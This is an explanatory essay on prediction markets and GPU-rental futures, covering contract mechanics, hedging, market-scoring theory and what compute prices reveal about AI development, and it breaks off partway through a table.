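# Prediction markets on AI compute prices and AI events, and their use in decisions about AI development

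## What these contracts are and which decisions they might inform

A prediction market is a venue where people trade contracts on future events. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) defines them by a payoff that "depends on unknown future events". The usual contract is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum, normally $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Because the payment is fixed, the price works as a rough probability, which people who never trade can use as a forecast. Most of the events have long come from elections and sport. Since 2026 traders have also been able to buy contracts on the future price of renting an AI chip, alongside contracts on which company will have the top model or what an AI firm will be worth. The two main venues are Kalshi, a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and its rival Polymarket. It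 is an open question whether any of these prices are informative enough to improve a decision about AI development.

Developers use compute to train and run AI models. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) uses the word for both processing power and the hardware behind it. Most compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), and the relevant ones here are Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200. Companies that do not own enough GPUs rent them by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. They can pay the spot price, which is the current price without a commitment, or sign for a year or more at a fixed rate. The sellers are cloud providers, data-centre operators and brokers. The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* describes a market of private two-party deals with little transparency. Carmen Li, whose firm Silicon Data compiles GPU price indexes, said in CME's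 announcement that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for identical capacity without knowing it.

### One contract on the rent of a chip

In August 2026 Kalshi offered a contract on whether the average hourly rent of an H200 that month would exceed $5. On 6 August the "yes" side cost 30 cents (Roberts 2026, *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*). If the average came out above $5, the buyer would receive $1, a profit of 70 cents. Otherwise the buyer would lose the 30 cents. For each contract, someone else paid 70 cents to take the "no" side, with the opposite gain and loss.

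Why read 30 cents as 30%? Suppose a trader thinks the probability of "yes" is *p*. Leaving fees aside, the trader's expected profit from buying is

0.70 × *p* − 0.30 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.30 dollars.

Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to make 10 cents per contract by buying "yes", while someone who puts it at 20% expects to make 10 cents by buying "no". Buying "yes" pushes the price up and buying "no" pushes it down, and the two roughly balanced at 30 cents that day. The price is only a rough guide to what well-informed people believe, because fees, the cost of tying up money and who chooses to trade can each shift it.

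Kalshi determines what its contracts pay using a settlement index, a published series of rental prices from a firm called Ornn. Polymarket uses the same index, according to Denk and Shehdula (2026), *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*. The terms in Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Dec 31, 2026* exclude any revision that Ornn makes to its figures after the contract expires, so a trader can be right about the corrected price and still lose. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards* describes a contract that Polymarket's US arm filed in August, which depends on whether Ornn's H100 index is at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027. Because it uses a single day's price, it could settle differently from a contract on the monthly average for the same chip.

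At any moment a contract has two prices. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest a seller will accept. Kalshi's glossary calls the gap between them the bid-ask spread. If the bid on the H200 contract were 28 cents and the ask 32 (invented figures), the spread would be 4 cents, and forecasters would normally quote the midpoint, 30 cents, as the price. A trader who bought at 32 cents and immediately sold would get back 28, an eighth less than they paid. Someone who believed the true chance was 31% would have no reason to buy or sell. When the spread is wide, the quoted price can therefore be somewhat wrong without anyone gaining by correcting it.

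Two more figures, volume and open interest, describe how busy a market is. Volume is the number of contracts people have traded, and open interest is the number they still hold. Allium's *Kalshi vs Polymarket* compares open interest to the bets still on a casino table. If one person buys 1,000 "yes" contracts from another at 30 cents each in a new market, volume and open interest are both 1,000. If the buyer then sells them all to a newcomer, volume rises to 2,000 and open interest stays at 1,000. If the original seller buys them back instead, open interest drops to zero. Dollar volume figures commonly count each contract at the $1 it might pay, as Pew Research Center (2026) does, so the first trade counts as $1,000 even though the buyer of "yes" spent $300.

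### Hedging, and how a futures contract differs

Some traders want to hedge rather than bet. Hedging means taking a position that pays off when one's business loses money, so that the gain offsets part of the loss. Roberts gives the example of Lufthansa, which had bought contracts fixing the price of more than 80% of the fuel it would soon need before the Iran war sharply raised jet fuel prices. The exchanges hope that AI companies will do the same with compute.

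A futures contract suits this better than an event contract because its gain or loss is proportional to the change in price. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out terms for futures on the H100 and the B200. Each contract represents 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. Every one-cent move in the hourly rent transfers $7.30 in cash from one side to the other, and no chips change hands. CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months.

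Now take a laboratory that will rent 100 H200s for a month at the spot price. That is 73,000 GPU-hours, for which it has budgeted $5 each. It could spend $15,000 on 50,000 "yes" contracts at 30 cents. Or, if CME's terms extended to the H200, it could buy 100 futures, here at $5 to keep the arithmetic simple. Without fees, the results would be these:

| Average rent in the month | Change in the laboratory's bill | Result of 50,000 event contracts | Result of 100 futures |
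|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $36,500 lower | $15,000 loss | $36,500 loss |
| $5.01 | $730 higher | $35,000 gain | $730 gain |
| $5.50 | $36,500 higher | $35,000 gain | $36,500 gain |
| $7.00 | $146,000 higher | $35,000 gain | $146,000 gain |

The futures offset any change in the laboratory's bill, so the laboratory also gives up the savings if prices fall. The event contracts pay far more than a one-cent rise would add to the bill, but only about a quarter of what a two-dollar rise would add. The most the laboratory can lose on them is its $15,000. The Kalshi market is also small. Traders held only about 517,000 open GPU contracts there in late July 2026, according to figures from the data firm Allium that Roberts quotes, so this hedge for a hundred chips would have equaled a tenth of the total. Either hedge can also fail if the index does not follow the price of the capacity the customer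 actually rents, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*.

For now, the comparison is partly hypothetical. CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026 but did not get regulatory approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). On 23 October, its chief executive was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking permission on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

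Futures would also give a price level, which a single event contract cannot. If a contract implies a 30% chance that the rent will be above $5, the expected rent could be $4.90 or $4.20. Kalshi addresses this by listing several thresholds for the same chip and date, which together give a rough probability distribution for the rent. An algorithm then combines its weekly and monthly contracts into a forward curve, which shows the implied rent for each date up to a year ahead.

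### The case its advocates make

The academic argument for prediction markets is older than any of these venues. *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007), whose signatories included several Nobel laureates, held that forecasts from such markets could substantially improve public and private decisions. The reasoning, which goes back to Friedrich Hayek, is that knowledge is scattered among many people and a market rewards each of them for adding what they know to the price. In 2008, 22 economists published a manifesto in the journal *Science*, citing "mounting evidence" that markets could beat conventional methods. That evidence concerned elections, printer sales and the weather, as Bloomberg Tax's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026) recalls. These all recur and are measured in much the same way each time, so extending the evidence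 to AI requires a further argument.

Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and counts himself among the optimists about such markets, listed their promised benefits in the magazine Asterisk (2026). People might use them to spot risks early, interpret news, plan around policy, hold leaders to their claims, and get information available nowhere else, such as forecasts of when AI will reach major milestones. But he judged the existing AI contracts too poor to help anyone choose a model provider or a regulation. His data end in early March 2026, and he looked mainly at contracts on which laboratory would have the top model, so his judgment may not apply to contracts on compute.

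The exchanges make stronger claims. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, advertises prediction markets as "quintessential truth machines", and Polymarket's, Shayne Coplan, has called his site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Kalshi launched its forward curves in July 2026. The announcement, *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (Markets Media, 2026), claimed "wisdom-of-the-crowd accuracy" for the curves and told data centres and AI companies that they could lock in prices months ahead. CME Group promises a public reference price and "a window into future AI spending". These companies earn money when people trade, so their claims are best treated as hypotheses.

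These contracts can be used for hedging or for forecasting, and a contract can be good for one without being good for the other. A company that hedges needs someone to take the other side and an index that resembles its own bills, but it doesn't need the price to be a good forecast. A ministry that only reads the price needs an accurate forecast, whether or not anyone can hedge with the contract. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts that he sees "a narrow lane" for Kalshi's forward curves but doubts that Kalshi has the infrastructure or the capital to handle large transfers of risk. His objection applies to hedging. The forecasts have to be judged on their record, which in July 2026 amounted to a few months of small trading.

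### Four decisions, and the number each one needs

Whether a price is useful depends on who is asking, and four cases cover most of the ground.

A laboratory or an academic group has to choose between renting chips now and renting them later. Imagine a university team with $200,000 and a project that needs 40,000 H200-hours. It can afford the project if the rent averages $5 an hour or less, so it needs the probability that the rent will exceed $5, which the price of Kalshi's contract implied. To decide whether to accept a fixed offer today, the team also needs the expected rent in the month when it would otherwise start. Based on figures from Armani (2026), the H100 rent implied by Kalshi's prices rose from about $1.70 an hour to about $2.75 between March and August 2026, which would have raised the cost of 40,000 H100-hours from $68,000 to $110,000. Such prices don't show whether chips will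 be available at all. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by April 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The prices also don't show how much work a newer chip will do in an hour, which matters because the team is ultimately paying for a finished project.

A lender financing a data centre is exposed to the same rents for much longer. The borrower repays out of rental income, so the lender wants to know, for every year of the loan, the probability that rents will fall below the level that covers the debt. Expectations about rents have been badly wrong before. According to SemiAnalysis, until late 2025 most observers expected H100 and H200 rents to drop considerably as newer chips arrived, and analysts criticised companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. Rents then recovered. A curve that runs for one year,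 or even CME's planned three, covers only the early part of a chip's six-year life. In *Compute Trading*, the trader who writes as cheapconvexity still lists data-centre investors among the natural hedgers, because their cash flows depend so heavily on GPU rents.

The third case is a funder planning AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It shares the university team's problem because its grantees rent chips. Its harder problem is timing, since a five-year project is a poor use of money if the systems it concerns arrive in two years. The funder would like to know the probability, for each of the next several years, that AI reaches a stated level of ability. It would also like to know how much an extra million dollars spent now would reduce eventual harm, compared with the same amount spent later. Someone could write an event contract for the probability,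 but the second question compares two courses of action, so no contract on a single event can answer it.

A government deciding whether to slow a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), or to allow it only on conditions such as outside testing, faces that difficulty in its purest form. Leaving aside the costs of delay, the number it wants is a difference:

P(serious harm if the run goes ahead) − P(serious harm if the government delays it or attaches conditions).

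The price of a contract on whether serious harm will occur combines the probability of harm if the government acts with the probability if it doesn't, weighted by how likely traders think action is, so neither probability can be read from the price alone. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to evaluate policies directly, a system he called futarchy. The natural tool for this is a conditional contract, which refunds traders if a stated condition is not met. Metaculus, a forecasting site that does not use real money, has tried conditional questions, but Schwarz, who used to work there, reports in Asterisk that the people who might have used the answers have not done so.

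## When theory says a price carries information, and why markets stay thin

The price of a contract can make these four decisions easier only if it reflects something the decision-maker doesn't already know. The usual reason to expect this is that prices draw on knowledge scattered among many people. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no planner could collect everyone's knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", but prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. If somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and other users economise without having to know why.

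Tin users move the price of tin through their ordinary buying. An event contract has no use apart from its payout, so knowledge reaches its price only if somebody trades on it. Suppose a broker learns in early August that a delivery of several thousand chips will arrive six weeks late. The contract on an H200 rent above $5 stands at 30 cents, and she now thinks the chance is 45%. She buys at 32 cents, then at 33, and continues until nobody is selling below 45 or she has staked as much as she is willing to risk. People who have never heard of the delivery can now see a higher price. She will probably make money if she is right about the market, while repeated mistakes would leave her with less to trade.

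### Is the price an average belief?

Saying that a price of 30 cents means a 30% chance is a stronger claim than saying that the price contains information. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that economists had made the stronger claim without any formal justification. In his model, every trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and cares only about expected profit. Each therefore spends the whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 30 cents, 100 "yes" contracts cost $30 and the 100 matching "no" contracts cost $70, so the "yes" buyers must hold 30% of the money. Because budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means that 30% of traders put the chance above 30%.

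We can infer nothing more from the price. If those traders put the chance barely above 30% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average belief is about 9%. If they are certain of "yes" and everyone else is just under 30%, the average is about 51%. In general, at a price *p* the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 50 cents, that is anywhere from 25% to 75%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people do not bet everything they have on a small edge. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, which means that doubling one's money is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. A trader with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* then buys

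*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)) contracts.

A trader with $1,000 who believes the probability is 40% would buy 476 contracts at 30 cents each, for $143. One who believes it is 31% would buy only 48. Because purchases grow in proportion to the gap between belief and price, buying and selling balance exactly when the price equals the average belief.

The result also requires that beliefs be unrelated to wealth and that nobody use the contract to hedge. If beliefs are related to wealth, the price is an average that gives richer traders more weight, which is not a problem if they became rich by being right. Wolfers and Zitzewitz ran simulations for other attitudes to risk. When they spread beliefs evenly over a ten-point range, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average belief. The gap grew when traders disagreed more, and it was largest for prices near zero or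 $1. They also compared market prices for football games with the probabilities stated by about 1,320 contest participants per game, and the prices stayed close to the average stated probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's assumptions the worst case for prediction markets, although Manski had suggested they might be a best case.

The evidence from football games favors their side of the argument, but AI contracts are a harder test. People disagree enormously about when AI will reach major milestones, and a contract on an early date may trade at a few cents. The simulated prices drifted furthest from average belief under these two conditions. A contract on next month's chip rental price is a less extreme case, but it violates the condition about hedging.

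Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied more bluntly that nobody had promised the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor, and that Manski had not shown that anything else predicted better. This is a fair point. A laboratory deciding when to rent chips wants to know what rents will do, and a price set by six well-informed brokers may predict rents better than the average opinion of a thousand amateurs. But the case for using prices then rests entirely on their track record rather than on theory, and for AI contracts that record is short. Manski himself suggested asking informed people for their probabilities directly and, if necessary, paying them for accuracy.

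### Why informed people may refuse to trade

The broker in the example found people willing to sell to her at 32 cents, even though a seller who sees a large buyer arrive should wonder what the buyer knows. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) extended this reasoning in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* and proved that, under certain conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade.

They illustrated it with a small example, retold here with added names and chips. The supply of chips can be in one of five states. Everyone knows the probability of each state occurring together with a rent above $5, and of it occurring together with a lower rent. Ada and Ben each have partial information about which state has occurred.

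| State | Probability of this state and a rent above $5 | Probability of this state and a lower rent | What Ada can tell | What Ben can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Ada and Ben consider an even $1 bet, which Ada wins if the rent is above $5. Say the true state is 3. Ada knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes a high rent twice as likely as a low one. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes a low rent twice as likely. Both want the bet because each has good evidence for winning it.

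Now suppose each considers what the other's acceptance would reveal. In state 1, Ben would know that a high rent was likely, and he would refuse. So when Ada knows only that the state is 1 or 2, she can infer from Ben's acceptance that it is 2, where she would probably lose, and she has to refuse as well. Similarly, when Ben knows only that the state is 4 or 5, he can infer from Ada's acceptance that it is 4, because she would refuse in state 5. He would probably lose in state 4, so he refuses too. Ada can work this out, so in state 3 she can infer from Ben's willingness to bet that the state is 3 and not 4. The bet is a coin toss in state 3, and she will decline it if she dislikes risk even slightly.

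The general theorem assumes that traders do not enjoy risk for its own sake, agree on how to interpret new evidence, and have already shared out their risks as well as they can, so that nobody is trading for insurance. It also assumes common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

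Milgrom and Stokey showed that prices can still adjust under these conditions to reflect everybody's information, even without any trades. But since nobody profits from knowing more, nobody has a reason to gather new information. For AI forecasting, this matters more than the missing trades, because it takes effort to work out when a laboratory will finish a model or how many chips will reach the rental market by March.

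People do trade in real markets. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) attributes the surprising amount of speculation to irrationality, or to people showing off their expertise as they do in bar bets. Somebody has to be trading for a reason other than knowing more. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models such people as "noise traders", who buy and sell without any special information. In the model, a single insider knows what the asset will be worth, and competing market makers set the price after seeing the total of all orders. The market makers cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest, so the noise traders' orders hide the insider's, and the insider profits at the noise traders' expense.

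In the simplest version, with one round of trading, the insider's expected profit is

½ × (standard deviation of the asset's value) × (standard deviation of the noise traders' total order).

In a futures market on chip rents, the eventual rent might have a standard deviation of 50 cents an hour, and the noise traders' net order a standard deviation of 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 137 of CME's planned contracts. A trader who knew the eventual rent could then expect to make $25,000. If the noise trading were a tenth as large, that trader could expect to make $2,500. A study of chip deliveries that cost $10,000 and revealed the eventual rent would therefore be profitable only in the busier market.

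In this model, the price stays equally accurate as noise increases, because the insider trades more heavily when the noise better conceals those trades, and the two effects cancel. The extra trading gives someone a reason to become informed. This is the theoretical reason to expect busy markets to forecast better than thin ones, although Schwarz, in Asterisk, found the link only in markets that lasted 90 days or more.

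### The missing traders, and whether compute has them

It is unclear who would play this part in a market on AI. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay by Whitaker and Mazlish in Works in Progress, divides traders in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", the professionals who profit from better analysis. Savers stay away because event contracts create no wealth. One trader's gain is another's loss, and both pay fees, whereas a share in a company can make all its holders richer. Gamblers want a quick result. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on the winner of that year's Wimbledon and £227,421 on a minor match under way at the Napoli Cup. Without savers and gamblers, sharps can trade only with each other, which is close to the situation in which Milgrom and Stokey proved that trade stops.

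Market size also matters to them. A 1% edge in a billion-dollar market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% edge in a $50 million market. In the essay's example of a small market, a trader believes a 50-cent contract should cost 60 cents but can buy only $100 worth before the price reaches that level. The trader would earn a few dollars and have to file an extra tax form.

The essay's title is out of date. Hanania points out in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige* that the venues became popular after a new US administration gave them a free hand. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026), published by an investor's research arm, reports that the two main venues together handled $24 billion of trading in April 2026, up from less than $5 billion in September 2025. But about 85% of Kalshi's volume was in sport, where the essay's argument would lead us to expect gamblers, because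 results come quickly and fans already care.

A weekly contract on which laboratory has the best model suits these traders because it settles fast and the rival laboratories have devoted supporters. A contract on whether an AI system will reach some scientific milestone by 2031 has neither attraction, though it is much closer to what a research funder needs to know. Traders in AI contracts also have unusually good reason to fear better-informed opponents. Employees of a laboratory know roughly when its next model will appear, so an outsider who offers to sell "yes" on an early release may find that the only eager buyers have seen the schedule.

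Compute differs in having natural hedgers. A laboratory that rents chips loses when rents rise, and the owner of a data centre loses when they fall. A trade between them makes both safer even if neither has private information, so Milgrom and Stokey's condition that nobody needs insurance does not hold. The Works in Progress essay makes the same exception for currencies, options and insurance, where professionals trade in huge volumes because companies come to them to shed risk. Hanson says people usually set up a market for hedging, which then attracts speculators, whose trading makes the price informative. Orange-juice futures, which exist for growers and juice companies, improved on the US government's weather forecasts.

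This argument has three weaknesses. First, a laboratory that has signed a two-year contract for chips at a fixed rate has already hedged and has little reason to trade. Second, hedgers may choose another instrument. Whitaker and Mazlish observe that where many companies need to hedge something, conventional finance has usually built a better product than an event contract, and CME's proposed futures could be that product here. Losing hedgers to futures would hurt Kalshi more than forecasting, since anyone could read the futures price instead. Third, and more awkwardly, a hedger in this market may also be an insider. A laboratory that buys protection just before a very large training run knows something about the coming demand for chips, and sellers who suspect this will charge everyone more.

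Hedging can also pull a price away from the probability. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the price at which a person would be indifferent between buying and selling a tiny amount. For a yes/no contract it is

*P* × *v*₁ / (*P* × *v*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *v*₀),

where *P* is the person's probability of "yes", *v*₁ is how much an extra dollar is worth to them if the event happens, and *v*₀ is how much it is worth if it does not. Say a laboratory and a data-centre owner agree that the chance of a high rent is 30%. High rents squeeze the laboratory, so a dollar is worth half as much again to it in that case, and it would pay up to 39 cents for "yes". The owner needs money most when rents are low and would sell for anything above 22 cents. They can trade happily at any price in between without disagreeing about the future at all. Speculators with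 no chips to worry about should pull the price back towards 30 cents, provided that there are enough of them.

### Paying for the information

A market with neither hedgers nor gamblers can still work if someone pays for it. Hanson considered cases where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. In an ordinary market, the price will not reflect that person's knowledge, because nobody will take the other side of the trade. His solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and can lose a limited amount of a sponsor's money.

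A market scoring rule builds on a scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened. The formula is designed so that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. In the version in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), anyone may replace the current forecast with their own. They receive the new forecast's score minus the old one's, so they gain if they improved the forecast and lose if they made it worse.

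For people who prefer to think in contracts, Chen and Pennock write the same rule as a cost function:

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + *e*^(*q*ₙ/*b*)).

Here *q*₁ is the number of contracts that traders hold on the first outcome, *q*₂ the number on the second, and so on for all *n* outcomes. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of any outcome *i* is *e*^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of all such terms, so the prices add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* means it takes more money to move the price.

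If every outcome starts at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, however many people trade. If *b* is $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $23,026 in a market on which of ten laboratories will have the top model, and $6,931 in a market on a yes/no question. The market works even with a single trader. Traders as a group can expect to gain what the sponsor expects to lose, so they have a reason to take part, which Milgrom and Stokey's traders lacked.

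How much does the trader earn? Suppose a yes/no contract stands at 50 cents and someone has found out that the chance is really 60%. Buying 4,055 "yes" contracts brings the price to 60 cents and costs $2,231. If the event happens, the trader makes $1,823; if it doesn't, the whole $2,231 is gone. The expected profit is

0.6 × $1,823 − 0.4 × $2,231 ≈ $201.

Two hundred dollars is a decent reward for a broker who already knows about the late delivery and needs five minutes to trade on it, but it would not pay for a week of research. An investigation that costs $10,000 and moves the probability from 50% to 60% would break even only if *b* were about $497,000, and the sponsor would have to be ready to lose $344,000. The reward rises roughly with the square of the change in probability, so a five-point move earns about a quarter as much. Only the first analyst to trade earns the reward, because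 a second who has done the same work finds the price already at 60 cents.

A sponsor who wants new research is therefore usually better off hiring a researcher, and a subsidised market makes more sense for collecting what people already know. Whitaker and Mazlish reach a similar view for different reasons. A sponsor has to pay enough to attract many traders, whereas a consultancy is paid once, and outsiders can read the market price for free. The extra accuracy may not change anything, since most people would act the same way on 60% as on 63%. A hired team can also explain its reasoning. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that a government might sensibly subsidise a few markets whose prices benefit everyone. One example might be a market on whether compute will be scarce next year, which would interest thousands of laboratories and universities that could never organise to share the cost. Burch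 reports that one exchange, Polymarket, was already doing something related in July 2026 by using its trading fees to compensate market makers. But the money raised that way depends on how much people trade, so it does little for questions that nobody finds entertaining.

### Contracts that pay years from now

The research funder wants probabilities for dates several years away, but prices on long contracts can stay wrong because trading ties up money. At 4% annual interest, a certain $1 in five years is worth about 82 cents today. Suppose a five-year contract on an AI milestone pays no interest on stakes, and a trader who is sure the chance is 30% wants a 4% annual return. The trader will buy "yes" only below 25 cents. "No" has an expected payout of 70 cents, worth 57.5 cents today, so the trader will buy it only when "yes" costs more than 42.5 cents. Between those prices, the trader has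 no reason to trade, even if 30% is right. For a contract that settles in a month, the gap is about a third of a cent.

An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money it holds. Burch puts Polymarket's rate at about 4% in July 2026. That rate would remove the problem for this trader, but not for one who expects 8% from shares.

Interest does not solve the other problem, which is that a dollar may not be worth the same in every future. Advanced AI might make goods so abundant that an extra dollar hardly matters, or bring a catastrophe after which nobody collects. Under Chen and Pennock's formula, a trader who puts the chance of such a transformation at 30%, but expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, would pay about 4 cents for "yes". A trader who expected money to become worthless would pay nothing, however likely the event. Someone who also puts the chance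 at 30%, but expects to lose their job to AI and need every dollar twice as much, would pay 46 cents. Some economists look for signs of the same expectations in long-term interest rates, which at least come from markets with much more money in them.

Hanson acknowledges that, without further assumptions, no one can separate what people believe from how much they value money in each outcome. He adds that forecasters in meteorology and economics have nonetheless done well with simple scoring rules. But rain does not change the value of a dollar, and for most traders neither does the price of renting an H200 in August. A contract on whether AI will transform the economy within ten years is fully exposed to the problem. Two people betting privately can partly avoid it by having the sceptic pay the pessimist now and the pessimist repay the money with interest if the world carries on as before.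 A standard event contract takes both stakes at the start and pays at the end, so someone who expects catastrophe has nothing to gain by buying it.

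## What the price of compute can and cannot reveal about AI development

A contract on next month's chip rent mostly avoids these problems, but even a perfect contract price would only forecast the rent. A research funder or a ministry wants to know what is happening in AI, so it has to infer what caused the rent to change.

In August, the CFTC, a US regulator, suggested in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute futures might spread information about "general trends in AI adoption". It drew on *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (Bandi, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes the AI industry as a five-layer cake: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Bandi places the compute market between infrastructure and models. The rent for compute reflects the layers below through the cost of building and running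 data centres, including chips and energy. It also reflects the layers above through the value of training models and of inference, which means running finished models for users. That value depends on how productive AI applications are and how widely people adopt them.

Bandi calculates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, equivalent to 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. Actual rental payments are much smaller, because companies that run their own chips pay no rent on them. The top of the range is three times the bottom, so even the current value of compute is quite uncertain.

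### A good that nobody can store

If a chip sits idle for an hour, its owner cannot sell that hour later. In Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026), Kelly Littlepage, whose company OneChronos is building a compute futures market, says compute "fails every measure of being a commodity" because nobody can store it, transport it or treat one unit as interchangeable with another.

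Idle chips also cost nearly as much as busy ones. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) estimates that 87% of the cost of inference is fixed regardless of how much the hardware is used. If an hour costs $2 in total, the owner saves only 26 cents by leaving the chip idle, so renting it out for 50 cents is still better. Rents can therefore fall a long way in a glut. In a shortage there is no stockpile to release, so the price rises instead (*The Graded Kilobyte*, 2026). Electricity also lacks a stockpile, and its spot price has at times exceeded 100 times the normal level, according to research cited in *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026). Compute prices may be somewhat calmer because some jobs can wait. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) describes work with a deadline but no fixed start time, which customers can move to cheaper hours.

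Storage matters for forecasting because it ties futures prices to today's price. Suppose copper costs $10,000 a tonne, and storing a tonne for six months costs $300, including interest. If six-month futures stood at $10,800, a trader could buy copper, sell futures against it, and earn $500 a tonne without predicting copper's price. Enough traders doing this would bring the gap between the futures price and today's price back to about $300. Storage also lets news of a shortage next spring raise the price of copper now, because people can buy it now and hold it.

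None of this works for GPU-hours. An H100 could rent for $2.75 today while futures for March stand at $4, and nobody could buy cheap hours now to deliver in March. Today's rent therefore contains rather little information about next year. The futures price contains more, but it is not a pure forecast:

futures price = expected spot price + risk premium.

The risk premium is what one side pays the other for taking on the risk. If traders expect a rent of $3.00 in March and laboratories are eager to protect themselves against a spike, futures might cost $3.20. If data-centre owners with debts to repay are more eager to protect themselves against a fall, futures might cost $2.80. In either case, anyone who took the futures price as a forecast would misjudge the expected rent by 20 cents.

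Xing expects a positive premium when demand is volatile and prices are prone to upward spikes, based on a model that the economists Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon built for electricity in 2002. That is plausible during a shortage, but until late 2025 lenders worried about falling rents, and that fear would push the premium the other way. Economists normally determine whether the premium is positive or negative by comparing years of futures prices with the spot prices that followed. Nobody can do that yet because CME's contracts still await approval. Kalshi's forward curve could also contain a premium, since hedgers can shift the prices of event contracts too.

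The rates that companies pay to reserve chips in advance are an imperfect substitute. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats such a reservation as a claim on something that becomes obsolete as new hardware arrives, sold by a company that might fail before delivering it. A reservation may be cheap just because the seller is financially weak.

### Three reasons for a higher rent

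Leaving aside the risk premium, a 20% rise in the rental price of an H100 over three months could have at least three quite different causes.

Compute prices can rise because demand for AI grows. SemiAnalysis gives this explanation for the 2026 price rise, citing the growth in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, the growing use of open models, and AI companies' spending of newly raised capital on GPUs. Prices can also rise because of a shortage of memory chips. Every AI processor needs a large amount of fast memory, so a shortage limits how many new processors reach data centres. Finally, a government might ban the sale of advanced chips to some country. Companies there would rent chips abroad instead, which would raise rental prices abroad even if demand for AI had not increased.

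Compute prices can rise because of stronger demand or because of a memory shortage. For a safety funder, stronger demand might be a reason to spend sooner, because revenue pays for larger training runs, while a shortage might be a reason to wait, because it slows everyone down. The funder can't tell from the price alone how much each cause contributed, which economists call an identification problem.

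A little algebra shows what a second observation adds. Let *D* be the percentage by which demand has grown, and *S* the percentage by which supply has shrunk, both measured at an unchanged rent. Suppose that renters cut their use by *a*% for each 1% rise in the rent, while owners offer *b*% more. Then, approximately,

change in rent = (*D* + *S*) / (*a* + *b*),

change in GPU-hours rented = (*b* × *D* − *a* × *S*) / (*a* + *b*).

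With the invented values *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, a 14% rise in demand with unchanged supply raises the rent by 20% and the number of hours rented by 4%. A 14% fall in supply with unchanged demand also raises the rent by 20%, but it reduces the hours rented by 10%. Anyone who sees both the rent and the hours rented can tell the two cases apart if they have a decent idea of *a* and *b*.

Even with data on quantity, the cause of a price rise can be unclear. An export rule and stronger demand have the same effect on a data centre outside the restricted country, which rents out more hours at a higher price. Knowing where the chips went can help distinguish the two. The table shows how each cause would change three other measurements. The changes are relative to what people had expected, because installed capacity has been growing so fast that nearly everything rises in absolute terms.

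| Cause of the higher rent | GPU-hours rented | Chip deliveries | Tokens sold to users |
|---|---|---|---|
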